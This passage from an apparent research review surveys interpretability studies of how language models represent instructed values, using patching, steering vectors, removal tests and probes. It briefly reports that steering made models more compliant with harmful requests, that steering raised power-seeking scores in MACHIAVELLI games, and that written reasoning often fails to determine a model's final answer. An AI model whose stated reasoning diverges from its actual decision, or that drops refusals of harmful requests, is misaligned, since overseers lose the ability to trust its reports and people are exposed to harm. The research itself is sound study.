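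Earlier work found that the last step is quite localised. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports that between one and four of the 32 attention heads in each layer contributed noticeably to any answer letter, and that patching mattered mainly at layer 24, where a single head accounted for the effect. A researcher searching for the components that most affect the choice between A and B could easily find such a head, which would matter equally whatever the question was about.

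The same split appears when the answers are words. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, gave models worked examples of a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The examples used "true" and "false" as answers in one run and "cat" and "dog" in the other. The researchers then copied the last token's activation from a run that had produced "true" into a run on a different test question that had produced "dog". The model should then say "true" if the activation already contained the answer word, or "cat" if it contained only the judgment.

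In Gemma-7B, patching around layers 18 to 20 produced "cat" most often. Tao and colleagues found the same sequence, an inferred answer followed by its wording, in larger models up to Llama-3.1-70B. In the test, the model must combine the first run's judgment with the second run's vocabulary, a combination neither run would have produced alone.

### Separating a transferred value from a transferred letter

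When two runs have the same options in the same order, patching a late layer at the last position can recover the whole difference between them just by transferring the letter of the chosen option.

Variengien and Winsor (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, showed how the contents of a prompt's last position change with depth. Each of their prompts combined a text with a request, such as a story and a question about the city where it takes place. They copied the last position's activation from one prompt into a second prompt with a different story and question. In Pythia-2.8b, copying it before layer 13 changed nothing. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it normally answers questions. After layer 27, it gave the answer to the first prompt, which was unrelated to the second prompt's story.

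They tested 18 models on 15 retrieval tasks, excluding combinations where the model did the task poorly. In 98 of the remaining 106 combinations, patching at some layer transferred the question without the answer. The patch also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with it after. The last position can therefore contain the request even when the request comes first, although Sharma and colleagues' narrower patch of selected heads transferred poorly in that order. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the same contrast between early and late layers: when a sentiment task was patched into a multiple-choice question, the model still answered with one of the question's letters after an early patch, but with a sentiment label after a late one.

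To run this kind of test on a value, a researcher can take the patch from another scenario with the opposite instruction and the letters reversed. Suppose the model is instructed to value "stimulation" and must choose between (A) staying at an agency and (B) going to a start-up. It answers B. In the other scenario, the instruction is "security", and a mountain guide with seasonal work can (A) keep guiding or (B) take a salaried job in a museum. The model answers B here too. The researcher then copies the activation at the last position of the guide run into the agency run. The model should now answer A if the patch transfers the value, because staying at the agency is the secure choice, and B if it transfers the letter.

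The model would also answer B if the patch did nothing, or if it transferred the choice of the second option in the list. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates an option's position from its letter by changing both between the two prompts. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses an answer that doesn't occur in the patched prompt, so if the model gives that answer, it must have come from the patch. A second version of the guide's question can combine these ideas by listing the museum job first as D and guiding second as C.

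| What the patch transfers | Museum job second, labelled B | Museum job first, labelled D |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | B | B |
| The instructed value | A | A |
| The chosen letter | B | D |
| The chosen place in the list | B | A |

Each row has a different pair of answers, so the two patches together distinguish all four cases. The guide's scenario also rules out the simpler explanation that the "A" answers come from a patch transferring only "make the change". Security favours a change for the guide but staying for the agency employee, so such a patch would favour the start-up.

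Running the test at every layer would show whether values follow the same sequence that Variengien and Winsor found for questions: no effect in early layers, a transferred value in the middle layers and a transferred letter in the last layers. If the value never transferred on its own, the instruction might still have acted earlier in the prompt, by changing how the model judged each option as it read it. Putting the instruction after the options would rule that out, so the value would have to act through later positions.

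Another approach is to patch the instruction itself when it comes first. Activations there can't contain the chosen letter, because the model hasn't yet read the options. But copying all of the instruction's activations at every layer is equivalent to replacing "stimulation" with "security" in the prompt, so it reveals nothing about how the model uses the value. Patching is more informative at points between the instruction and the answer, where the model has already combined the value with the scenario but hasn't yet chosen a letter.

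## Does the internal signal carry the value's meaning, its name or a tendency to comply?

A successful patch doesn't rule out shortcut matching, because a network that only matches words also uses the instruction to choose an action. To learn what the copied state carries, researchers have to change the wording, the language or the task and see whether the state still has the same effect.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that internal states that strongly affect a model's answers can be specific to one question format. It studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task that it would otherwise infer from examples in the prompt. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. Vectors built from other attention heads, chosen because they encode a concept consistently across formats, steered the model better in new formats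 and languages but worse in the original format. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that such vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 when the format changed to multiple choice. An instructed value could likewise have one state that drives the choice in a particular test and another that stays the same across tests.

### What each hypothesis predicts

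An internal state that affects an instructed choice could carry the value's meaning, its name along with words that often accompany it, or a general tendency to do what the prompt says. If a researcher has found a direction using English prompts that name the value, changing the experiment should produce different results under each of these three hypotheses.

| Change to the experiment | Meaning | Name | Compliance |
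|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction describes the value without naming it | The activation still moves along the direction | Little or no movement | The activation still moves along the direction |
| The questions are in another language | Steering still favours the value | Weaker effect, unless the model links the name to its translation | Steering strengthens any instruction in the prompt |
| The options contain no words linked to the value | Steering still favours the right option | Little effect | Steering strengthens any instruction in the prompt |
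| The instruction is about something else, such as format | No effect | No effect | The model follows the instruction more often |

A tendency to comply can't favour either option without an instruction to follow. In the job example, the logit difference in favour of staying was 3 under "security" and 1 under "stimulation". We can treat this as a default of 2, plus 1 for security or minus 1 for stimulation. If steering tripled the tendency to comply, the differences would become 5 and −1, and the model would choose the start-up under "stimulation". Steering towards security would instead raise both differences. Steering under both instructions therefore separates the two hypotheses, whereas patching activations between the two runs would miss a compliance signal that is equally strong in both.

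### Value vectors with and without an instruction

Han and colleagues come closest to separating the three signals. They collected 26,334 real user queries and had models answer them with an empty system prompt and with system prompts that named and defined a Schwartz value, drawn from 500 versions. GPT-4o-mini then sorted each set of responses into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. It agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample of 300 items. The value vector at a given layer is

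v = average activation over responses that express the value − average activation over responses that don't

This gives an instructed vector and an uninstructed vector for each value. (Han and colleagues call them "prompted" and "intrinsic".)

The instructed vector is computed by subtracting one group of responses from another. Both groups come from runs with the instruction, so any constant effect of the instruction cancels out, leaving the difference between responses in which the model followed the instruction and responses in which it didn't. That difference could be the value itself, but a general tendency to comply would also separate the two groups. The groups can also differ in topic. In the published example for achievement, the response that expresses the value answers a question about increasing one's salary, and the other answers a question about not tying self-worth to productivity.

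To find what the instructed vector p adds to the uninstructed vector u, they removed the overlap between the two:

p without the overlap = p − [(p · u) / (u · u)] × u

For example, if p is (3, 4) and u is (5, 0), then p · u is 15 and u · u is 25, so the ratio is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (5, 0) from p leaves (0, 4), which is orthogonal to u. Swapping p and u in the formula gives the part of the uninstructed vector that is orthogonal to the instructed one.

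They added each vector, multiplied by 4, to the activation at every token in Qwen2.5-7B. The model then filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, rating on a six-point scale how much it resembled people who hold various values. In another version, it answered freely and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the steered value's score rose, averaged over ten values. The five languages are English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

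| Vector | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free answers, English | Free answers, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +1.04 |
| Uninstructed | +1.86 | +1.74 | +1.03 | +0.98 |
| Instructed, overlap removed | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Uninstructed, overlap removed | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.57 | +0.48 |

On the English questionnaire, removing the overlap between the two vectors eliminated most of the uninstructed vector's effect, while the instructed vector kept about half of its effect. Han and colleagues infer that the instructed vector contains extra information. Removing the overlap also shortened the instructed vector by 32% to 73%, so part of its lost effect may come from its reduced length rather than from missing content.

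The free answers don't show the same advantage. Without the overlap, the two vectors had almost equal effects (+0.52 and +0.57 in English). This may be because every item on the questionnaire describes someone who holds the value being measured. A tendency to agree would therefore raise the score for any value, and the instructed vector may carry more of that tendency. Han and colleagues also used the questionnaire to choose the layer and strength, which may have inflated the questionnaire results.

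The overlap between the instructed and uninstructed vectors is evidence that the instructed vector carries more than the instruction's wording. The two vectors for the same value have a positive cosine similarity, even though the uninstructed one comes from runs in which no system prompt mentioned a value. But both come from activations averaged over whole responses, and a response that expresses security is likely to mention safety whether or not the prompt did. The overlap could therefore come partly from shared vocabulary in the responses.

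### Separating a value from its vocabulary

The vectors came from English responses but also worked on translated questionnaires. The instructed vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 1.49 points in Chinese, 2.71 in Spanish, 2.46 in French and 1.95 in Korean. Transfer was much worse in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, even at half the steering strength. Its English score rose by 0.65, but its Chinese score fell by 0.50 and its Korean score by 1.59.

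Han and colleagues take the transfer as a sign that the vectors capture a value's meaning independently of language, but their own vocabulary analysis suggests that the vectors could carry the value's name instead. They multiplied each vector by the matrix that converts the final activation into logits, to find the tokens that the vector makes more likely. For security, the instructed vector without the overlap promoted "security", "safety" and several Chinese words for security. Across all ten values, 20.2% of the 25 tokens that this component promoted most were not English, compared with 4.7% for the full instructed vector and 2.0% for the uninstructed one. The model apparently links a value's name to its translations, so a signal for the name could also work in other languages. The component had a larger effect on the questionnaire in Spanish, French and Korean (+1.89 to +1.96) than in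 English (+1.31).

These word lists come from the last layer, while steering worked best around the middle of the network. A vector computed at the last layer from written responses will reflect the words in those responses, and the vector in the middle layers may carry something more abstract. Word lists also don't clearly separate meaning from association. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) built its vectors without instructing the model to hold a value. Its achievement vector promoted "perseverance" and "persistence", and its hedonism vector promoted "indulge" and "treats". None of these words names the value, but a network could produce them by association alone.

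Describing the value without naming it is a more direct test. Han and colleagues turned questionnaire items into instructions to check whether the instructed vectors narrow the model's vocabulary only because the prompt supplies keywords. The instruction for achievement, for example, describes someone who seeks out difficult tasks and feels most satisfied when others recognise the results. On a length-adjusted measure of how varied the steered responses were, the uninstructed vectors scored 0.422, the ordinary instructed vectors 0.322 and the vectors from unnamed descriptions 0.400. Removing the name and keywords closed more than three quarters of the gap between the instructed and uninstructed vectors. But the range of tokens that the vectors promoted barely widened, from 0.141 to 0.159, compared with 0.313 for the uninstructed vectors.

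Han and colleagues conclude that concentrating on a narrow vocabulary is a basic property of instructions. The first comparison suggests that keywords account for much of the narrowing in what the model writes. The meaning hypothesis predicts that describing a value without naming it moves the activations along the same vector as naming it, but neither comparison shows whether this happens. The probes in *BACH-V* did transfer to stories that never name the value, but the model was not instructed to act on the value in that test.

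### What the neurons respond to

Han and colleagues also looked for the neurons that contribute to the vectors. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. The instructed and uninstructed vectors for a value span a plane, and the researchers selected the neurons whose output vectors have the largest projections onto it. They then defined two perpendicular axes in the plane: a shared axis, along the direction in which both vectors extend most, and a contrast axis, which has an instructed end and an uninstructed end. They put a neuron in one of three groups if its output lay within 30 degrees of the shared axis, the instructed end or the uninstructed end.

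Multiplying neuron activations by 7 in Qwen2.5-7B raised English questionnaire scores by 1.28 points for shared neurons, 0.66 for instructed ones and 0.03 for uninstructed ones. Shared neurons outnumbered the others at every selection threshold tested, so comparing the groups' strength fairly would require equal numbers of neurons.

To find out what a neuron responds to, they ran 50,000 passages of web text through the model and had GPT-4o-mini summarise the ten that activated the neuron most. They report that instructed neurons are closely tied to the keywords and definitions in the system prompts. One instructed neuron for security responds to language about danger, warnings and threats, and one for stimulation responds to adventure and thrills. Uninstructed neurons respond more to situations in which a value tends to come up. For achievement, these include personal projects and setbacks.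 They interpret shared neurons as representing abstract ideas such as collective welfare.

The full lists only partly support this account. Of the three shared neurons listed for security in Qwen2.5-7B, two respond mainly to proper names and the third to things that exceed a limit, such as an overflow. An instructed neuron for benevolence responds to descriptions of altruism and community service rather than to a keyword. Only 5.0% to 8.7% of the selected neurons, depending on the selection threshold, had an explanation with an identifiable link to values. Some instructed neurons seem tied to keywords, but they are too small a sample to characterise everything the instruction adds.

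### Relations between values and effects on actions

If the ten signals carried only unrelated names, we would not expect them to form Schwartz's circle. To test for the circle, Han and colleagues reduced the ten shared axes to points, rotated and scaled them to fit the theoretical positions as closely as possible, and calculated R², where 1 is a perfect fit. For the four broad groups of values in Qwen2.5-7B, R² was 0.71, but random directions reached 0.56 because four points are easy to rotate into a fairly good fit.

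The ten separate values are a harder test. The shared axes had an R² of 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.23 for random directions. In the other two models they barely beat random directions (0.254 against 0.247 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.244 against 0.239 in Qwen2.5-1.5B), and the confidence intervals overlapped. The shared axes beat shuffled value labels by more, as the shuffled labels scored about 0.17 in all three models. The vectors therefore contain some of the circle's broad structure, but the evidence for its finer order is weak outside one model. Part of this structure could also come from word associations, because words for compatible values tend to appear in similar texts.

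The most relevant evidence for action choice comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that scores players for seeking power and for violating ethical norms. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the instructed power vector raised its power-seeking score by 11.3%, and the instructed benevolence vector lowered it by 3.1%. The uninstructed power vector raised the score by 6.6%, and the uninstructed benevolence vector lowered it by 3.2%. A tendency to comply can't explain why power and benevolence had opposite effects. The games test choices instead of self-descriptions, but Han and colleagues did not remove words about power from the available actions.

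### A direction common to all ten values

Subtracting a value's uninstructed vector from its instructed vector gives the change made by the instruction. Han and colleagues found that these changes point in partly the same direction for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 between pairs. Unrelated directions in a 3,584-dimensional space would have a cosine close to 0. The mean direction of the changes accounted for 48% to 68% of their variance. So instructions to value security and to value stimulation shift the model's internal vectors in partly the same direction, even though they favour opposite actions.

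Han and colleagues propose that this common direction represents compliance with the system prompt. That fits how they built the instructed vectors, which contrast responses that followed an instruction with responses that didn't. But the common direction could also come from the uninstructed vectors being subtracted. If all ten shared some feature, such as a typical topic or writing style, it would appear in every difference with a minus sign.

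Tests of the interpretation on instructions unrelated to values gave mixed results. One task was to translate text into Spanish or French, making a person of unspecified gender a woman or a man. The other was to meet easily checked requirements, such as including a keyword or limiting the length.

| Task and model | Without steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered translation, Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 41% | 45% |
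| Gendered translation, Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 45% | 52% |
| Checked requirements, Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 29.2% | 30.4% |
| Checked requirements, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.3% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Checked requirements, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.9% | 9.2% | 9.6% |

Han and colleagues say the results on checked requirements were poor because steering can't give a model abilities it lacks. This could explain a lack of improvement but not a fall by half, since the models had met many of these requirements before steering. The steering may have damaged the models' outputs, or the direction may represent something narrower than compliance, such as adopting the role in a system prompt. Steering also made models more likely to go along with harmful requests, which could reflect a weaker tendency to refuse rather than greater obedience in general.

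A more specific test would add the common direction in the job example, once with "security" as the instructed value and once with "stimulation", and check whether the two logit differences move apart. They should if the direction carries a tendency to comply.

### Why steering doesn't measure each signal's share

These experiments suggest that all three signals are present. The overlap between instructed and uninstructed vectors carries information about the value that doesn't depend on an instruction, part of the instructed vector promotes the value's name, and a common direction affects how models respond to at least some other instructions. The evidence that this common direction exists is stronger than the evidence that it reflects a tendency to comply.

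The sizes of the steering effects don't show how much each signal contributes when a model acts on an ordinary instruction. That also depends on how far the instruction moves the activation along each direction:

contribution ≈ distance the instruction moves the activation × effect per unit of distance

A direction's estimated contribution to the logit difference is the effect of steering one unit along it, multiplied by how far the instruction moves the activation in that direction. Suppose steering by one unit changes the logit difference by 0.5 along a meaning direction and by 0.1 along a name direction. If the instruction moves the activation by 1 unit along the meaning direction and 10 along the name direction, their contributions are 0.5 and 1.0. The name then matters twice as much, even though its effect per unit is one-fifth as large. This calculation assumes that effects grow in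 proportion to distance and don't interact, which may not hold.

Han and colleagues chose how far to shift the model's internal state when they added four times a vector. They didn't remove the shared component, the name-related component or the common direction from a model that was acting on an instruction, so they couldn't measure how its choices would change without them. The altruism study in the Dictator Game started from a real instructed choice and did replace internal features, but it used only one pair of persona words, so it couldn't separate generosity from the word "generous". The two approaches would complement each other if researchers applied them to the same choices.

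### Effects on compatible and opposed values

A vector that carries the meaning of security should also push a model towards conformity, its neighbour on Schwartz's circle, and away from stimulation. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 values from a more detailed version of the circle. Each question had two answers, one supporting a value and one neutral towards it. Most of the supporting answers came from arguments written by people, and a language model wrote most of the neutral ones. The researchers steered a model towards one value and measured how much more often it chose the answers that supported each of the others.

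This gives 380 ordered pairs of different values. Some vectors raise almost every score and some values are easy to raise, so they subtracted the average for each steered value and each tested value. This also removes much of what a general tendency to agree would produce. They then calculated

transfer score = average over all pairs of [remaining change × cos(18° × k)]

where k is the number of steps between the two values on the circle. Neighbours get a weight of 0.95, values five steps apart get 0, and opposites get −1. Helping a neighbour and suppressing an opposite therefore both raise the score.

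They compared seven steering methods. Four start from the difference between a model's activations on answers that support the target value and on answers that don't, as Han and colleagues' method does for responses. The other three train a vector to make the model give the supporting answer, without restricting the vector's direction. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the activation-based methods raised the choice of supporting answers by 9.4 to 11.7 percentage points, and the trained vectors raised it by 5.5 to 9.6 points. Despite the similar gains, the trained vectors had transfer scores close to zero, much lower than those of the activation-based methods.

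The vectors' directions followed the same split. Abootorabi and colleagues correlated the cosine similarities between vectors with the similarities the circle predicts, and found correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 for activation-based methods and 0.03 to 0.12 for trained vectors. Without any steering method, the model's average activations for answers supporting each value gave 0.22. A vector can therefore be good at producing answers that fit a value without having the expected relations to other values, and testing only the target value would not reveal this.

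The comparison is harder to interpret in Llama-3.1-8B. Three activation-based methods raised target choices by 17.6 to 19.9 points, compared with 6.0 to 7.5 for the fourth and for all the trained vectors, so stronger steering could account for some of their better transfer. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the transfer score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the match to Schwartz's circle and 0.78 with the gain on the target value. With so few combinations, this difference doesn't show that the circle is the better predictor. The gap between the correlations was wider (0.18) on a second measure, which covers only whether transfer follows Schwartz's grouping of values.

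Abootorabi and colleagues also paraphrased every question and answer and rebuilt the vectors. When they built the vectors by subtracting average activations, the correlation with the circle stayed at 0.46 in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The circle therefore doesn't depend on particular phrasings, but the vectors could still reflect a value's name, since a paraphrased answer about safety may still contain the word "safe".

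Overlapping labels are a more serious problem. People had often assigned several values to the same argument, and compatible values are likely to occur together, so two vectors could be similar because they come partly from the same arguments. When the researchers favoured arguments with only one label, which made up about half of the new sample, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The correlation for ordinary activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change in the sample may explain part of the drop. The researchers repeated the analysis of directions on this sample, but not the transfer test.

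It is also unclear how far the results apply to instructed values. The transfer tests used base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. When the same subtraction method was used on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation with the circle was only 0.24. None of the steering started from an instruction to act on a value. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) gave models several target values at once and found that opposed pairs led to trade-offs, in which the models tended to favour one value over the other. This fits Schwartz's theory but doesn't identify the internal signal responsible.

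Word associations could produce even perfect transfer around the circle. None of these experiments steers a model in two situations where the same value favours opposite actions, such as one with a stable agency and one with an agency about to close.

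## Can a value be represented without governing the action?

A removal test is the reverse of steering. It takes a signal out of a model that is following an instruction and checks whether the choice still follows. If h is the activation and d is the direction for the instructed value, with length 1, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · d) d

Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (4.2, 2.6) under "security" and (3, 1) under "stimulation". The dot products are 4.6 and 2.6. Subtracting 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the first activation leaves (1.44, −1.08), and subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the second leaves the same point. This activation alone therefore no longer gives later layers any information about which of the two instructions was used.

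In the job example, the logit differences under the two instructions were 2 apart. If removing the direction shrinks this gap to 0.5, three quarters of the instruction's effect depended on the direction. General damage to the model could also shrink the gap, so the test needs a control. Removing a random direction is a weak control because activations in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly extend along a random direction, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control removes an unrelated direction along which the activation extends just as far. Setting the position along d to its average, here 3.6, instead of 0 can also help, because there may be no prompt that produces a position of 0.

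Elazar and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) to find out whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode. The recent evidence comes from studies of messages between players, forbidden words, beliefs about a map, tool calls and costs. None of these studies involved an instruction to act on a value, so they can show how a represented value might fail to govern a choice, but not how often this happens.

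In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran a removal test on models playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose A or B. Each does better by choosing B, whatever the other does, but both do better if both choose A than if both choose B. When the players could exchange a one-sentence, non-binding message before each round, Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action between rounds 13.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% without messages. The researchers computed a direction in the model's activations as the difference between the average after messages about mutual benefit and the average after messages that put the sender first. They then removed this direction at the last token whenever the model chose an action.

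Removing the direction at layer 20, 22 or 24 (of 28) significantly increased switching in both Qwen and Falcon 3 7B, but removing it at any layer up to 18 did not. The largest effect in Qwen was at layer 22, where switching rose from 6.0% to 70.0%. The model's choice in each round still had little uncertainty, about as much as a 97% preference for one action, so the removal had not simply made its choices random.

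Each changed action becomes part of the history that both players see in the next round, so the 64-point increase doesn't measure the effect on a single choice. Lorè and colleagues used random directions as a control for steering but not for removal. The two kinds of message also recommend different actions, so the direction may represent the recommended action instead of the consideration behind it.

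### When removal has no effect

The lack of an effect in the earlier layers is harder to interpret. The model may not use the direction there, or later layers may read the message again from earlier tokens. Later layers may also make up for the loss, like the backup components that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

Later layers can recover information about an instruction after it is removed at one position. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. For 250 of these prompts, Rana replaced the activation at the last position with the one from a run without the ban. At layers up to 17 (counting from 0), this changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01. Rana's explanation is that later layers can still retrieve information about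 the ban from other positions.

The results for later layers support this explanation. On prompts where the model had obeyed the ban, replacing the activation after the final layer, 27, raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. This must be the ban's entire effect, because no information moves between positions after that layer. Replacing the activation after layer 24 or 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07. The replacement at layer 25 put the last position in the state it would have had without the ban, so the remaining effect, at least 0.31, must have come from the last two layers attending to earlier tokens. An experimenter who removed the ban's trace from the last position at layer 25 would therefore have concluded that the ban hardly mattered.

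The same could happen with a value named at the start of a prompt. Removing the value's direction at every position and in many layers would leave fewer copies, but it would also disturb the model more, which makes the matched control more important.

Rana also looked at the 624 prompts where the ban failed. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when its probability without the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. In the second group, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average where the model obeyed and by 0.19 where it didn't. Some of this difference follows from the definition of failure, since a model that gives the forbidden word usually assigns it a high probability.

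At the last position, the model's attention to the ban was almost the same whether it obeyed or not. In the final layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures, while the multilayer perceptron raised it by 9.7 and 12.4, respectively. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. An instructed value could be outweighed by a default in the same way, as "stimulation" is in the job example when the model still chooses to stay.

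### The gap between beliefs and moves

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how far a model's actions depart from what it represents. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9 × 9 grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 steps, the model saw the whole map, wrote out its reasoning and moved one cell. The "values" here are the researchers' estimates of how much the model prefers each state of the game, and no prompt told the model to have those preferences.

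Probes were used to estimate the model's beliefs about its situation. When tested on new states before the model reasoned, they were always right about whether the model had the key and whether the door was open, and they placed the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key, 88.6% for the door and 60.8% for the position.

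To estimate values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour. It looks for the values that make the observed moves most probable, assuming that

P(move) = exp(value of the resulting state) / sum of exp(value of the resulting state) over all four moves

Each state's value is a weighted sum of the model's activations in that state. The belief-action gap combines the two estimates:

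gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made

The expectation is an average over the positions where the model might believe it is. In one constructed example, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings actions closer to the model's beliefs and preferences, even though the decoded beliefs become less precise.

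However, the values were estimated from the same kind of moves that the gap evaluates. The estimates predicted 45.2% of moves in new states after reasoning but only 29.2% before it, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap therefore includes errors in the estimates, and it may have fallen partly because they were a better fit for moves made after reasoning.

Two other results are more direct evidence that the model had information it didn't act on. In a related experiment, the same method predicted the optimal move 96.0% of the time but the model's own move only 45.4% of the time. Optimal moves are easier to predict because they depend only on the state of the game, while the model's moves also reflect random sampling. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately.

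Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves by editing its activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning. A probe on these activations predicted how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one move, with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. The edits were much less successful at producing a particular move.

| Intervention | Produced the intended move |
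|---|---|
| Steering towards a target move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copying a small part of the activations from another decision | 0% |
| Copying all the activations over the 12 tokens, at the best layer | 20.8% |
| Replacing the written reasoning with most of another decision's reasoning | 68.9% |

Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information despite the weak results. They tested only certain layers and kinds of edit, and they know of no steering direction that works on this model, which they would need to confirm that their method can succeed. The probe also measured how decisive the model was rather than which move it favoured, so there was little reason to expect that an accurate probe would also control the model's choice.

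The comparison with text is also uneven. Replacing the text removed the original reasoning, but editing the activations left it in the context, where later layers could read it again, as they did with Rana's bans.

### Deciding before or during the written reasoning

An instruction could determine the model's choice while the model reads the prompt, in which case the written reasoning would justify a choice already made. Or the instruction could influence the choice mainly through what the model writes.

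*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) reports evidence that models decide early whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Probes trained on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.90 for each model on each of two sets of requests. Much of the decision may be predictable from the prompt alone, since some requests come with no tools at all. Early decisions are also not universal. In *Why2Speak*, a probe applied before the reasoning barely outperformed a text baseline.

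Esakkiraja and colleagues then averaged each model's activations separately for cases where it went on to call a tool and cases where it did not, and steered the model along the difference between the two averages. When the models reasoned first, the strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and whether the steering pushed toward or away from a tool call. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen declined without steering, but with steering its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

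This looks like reasoning that justifies a decision already made, but the steering continued while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate the state before the reasoning. Qwen was also harder to steer with its reasoning switched off. On one set of requests, steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without, and suppressed one in 49% of cases with reasoning and 18% without. The reasoning text probably carried or amplified part of the effect, because switching it off shouldn't have weakened the steering so much if it only justified a fixed decision.

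In the grid world, the model mostly formed its choice during the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. The move it would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

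When one decision's prompt was combined with the beginning of another decision's reasoning, the model favoured the move that matched the reasoning. It gave that move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that matched the prompt, whether the transplanted text was 10%, 50% or 90% of the original reasoning. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct also switched the answer in 62.5% of cases where the model had been at least 95% confident, and in every case where its confidence was below 70%. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed its move only 5.8% of the time.

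The transplanted reasoning may have worked by giving the model false information. Most of what the model writes before choosing a move describes the map, so text from another decision would misstate its location. Okcu and colleagues also made the model answer immediately after the inserted text, so it had no chance to detect the error.

An activation can strongly influence which answer a model mentions next while having little effect on its final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon had Qwen3.5-4B solve puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the layer-20 activation from just before the model named one candidate and copied it to the position just before it named another. The next candidate the model mentioned was the copied one in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the activation came from a random position in the same reasoning.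 The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any intervention.

The high rate for the next mention is unsurprising because an activation just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write that name. The low rate for the final answer might not hold for values. The model could still work out a puzzle's one correct answer from the rest of the text, but a choice between two jobs has no single correct answer to work out. Han, Kim and Jeon call the swap exploratory and did not decide in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

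Their probes showed a similar difference between the candidate the model was about to mention and its final answer. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. In Qwen3-8B, on general-knowledge questions and with a different probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned. A researcher who finds "stay" in the activations halfway through the reasoning therefore has to check whether the model is about to choose it or only discuss it.

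Written reasoning doesn't always control the answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write a structured intermediate step, such as a completed grading rubric or a trace of a program's variables, and then give an answer that follows from it by a fixed rule. The researchers edited the intermediate step and checked whether the answer changed to match. When tracing programs, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. It could work out the result from the program itself without using the trace. In chemistry grading, where the score is a sum over the rubric, Qwen3-32B's answer matched its own rubric 85% of the time and the edited rubric 86% of the time.

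Somov and colleagues conclude that intermediate text influences these models without reliably determining their answers. Its influence seems to depend on whether the prompt offers another way to reach the answer. An instructed value is in the prompt, so a model could use it directly from there, regardless of its intermediate text.

Transplanting reasoning between two value instructions would test this directly. In the job example, both runs describe the same situation, so the transplant would not introduce false facts. The reasoning should stop before it recommends an option, or the transplant would simply transfer the answer. These are invented logit differences in favour of staying:

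| | Reasoning written under "security" | Reasoning written under "stimulation" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says "security" | 6 | −3 |
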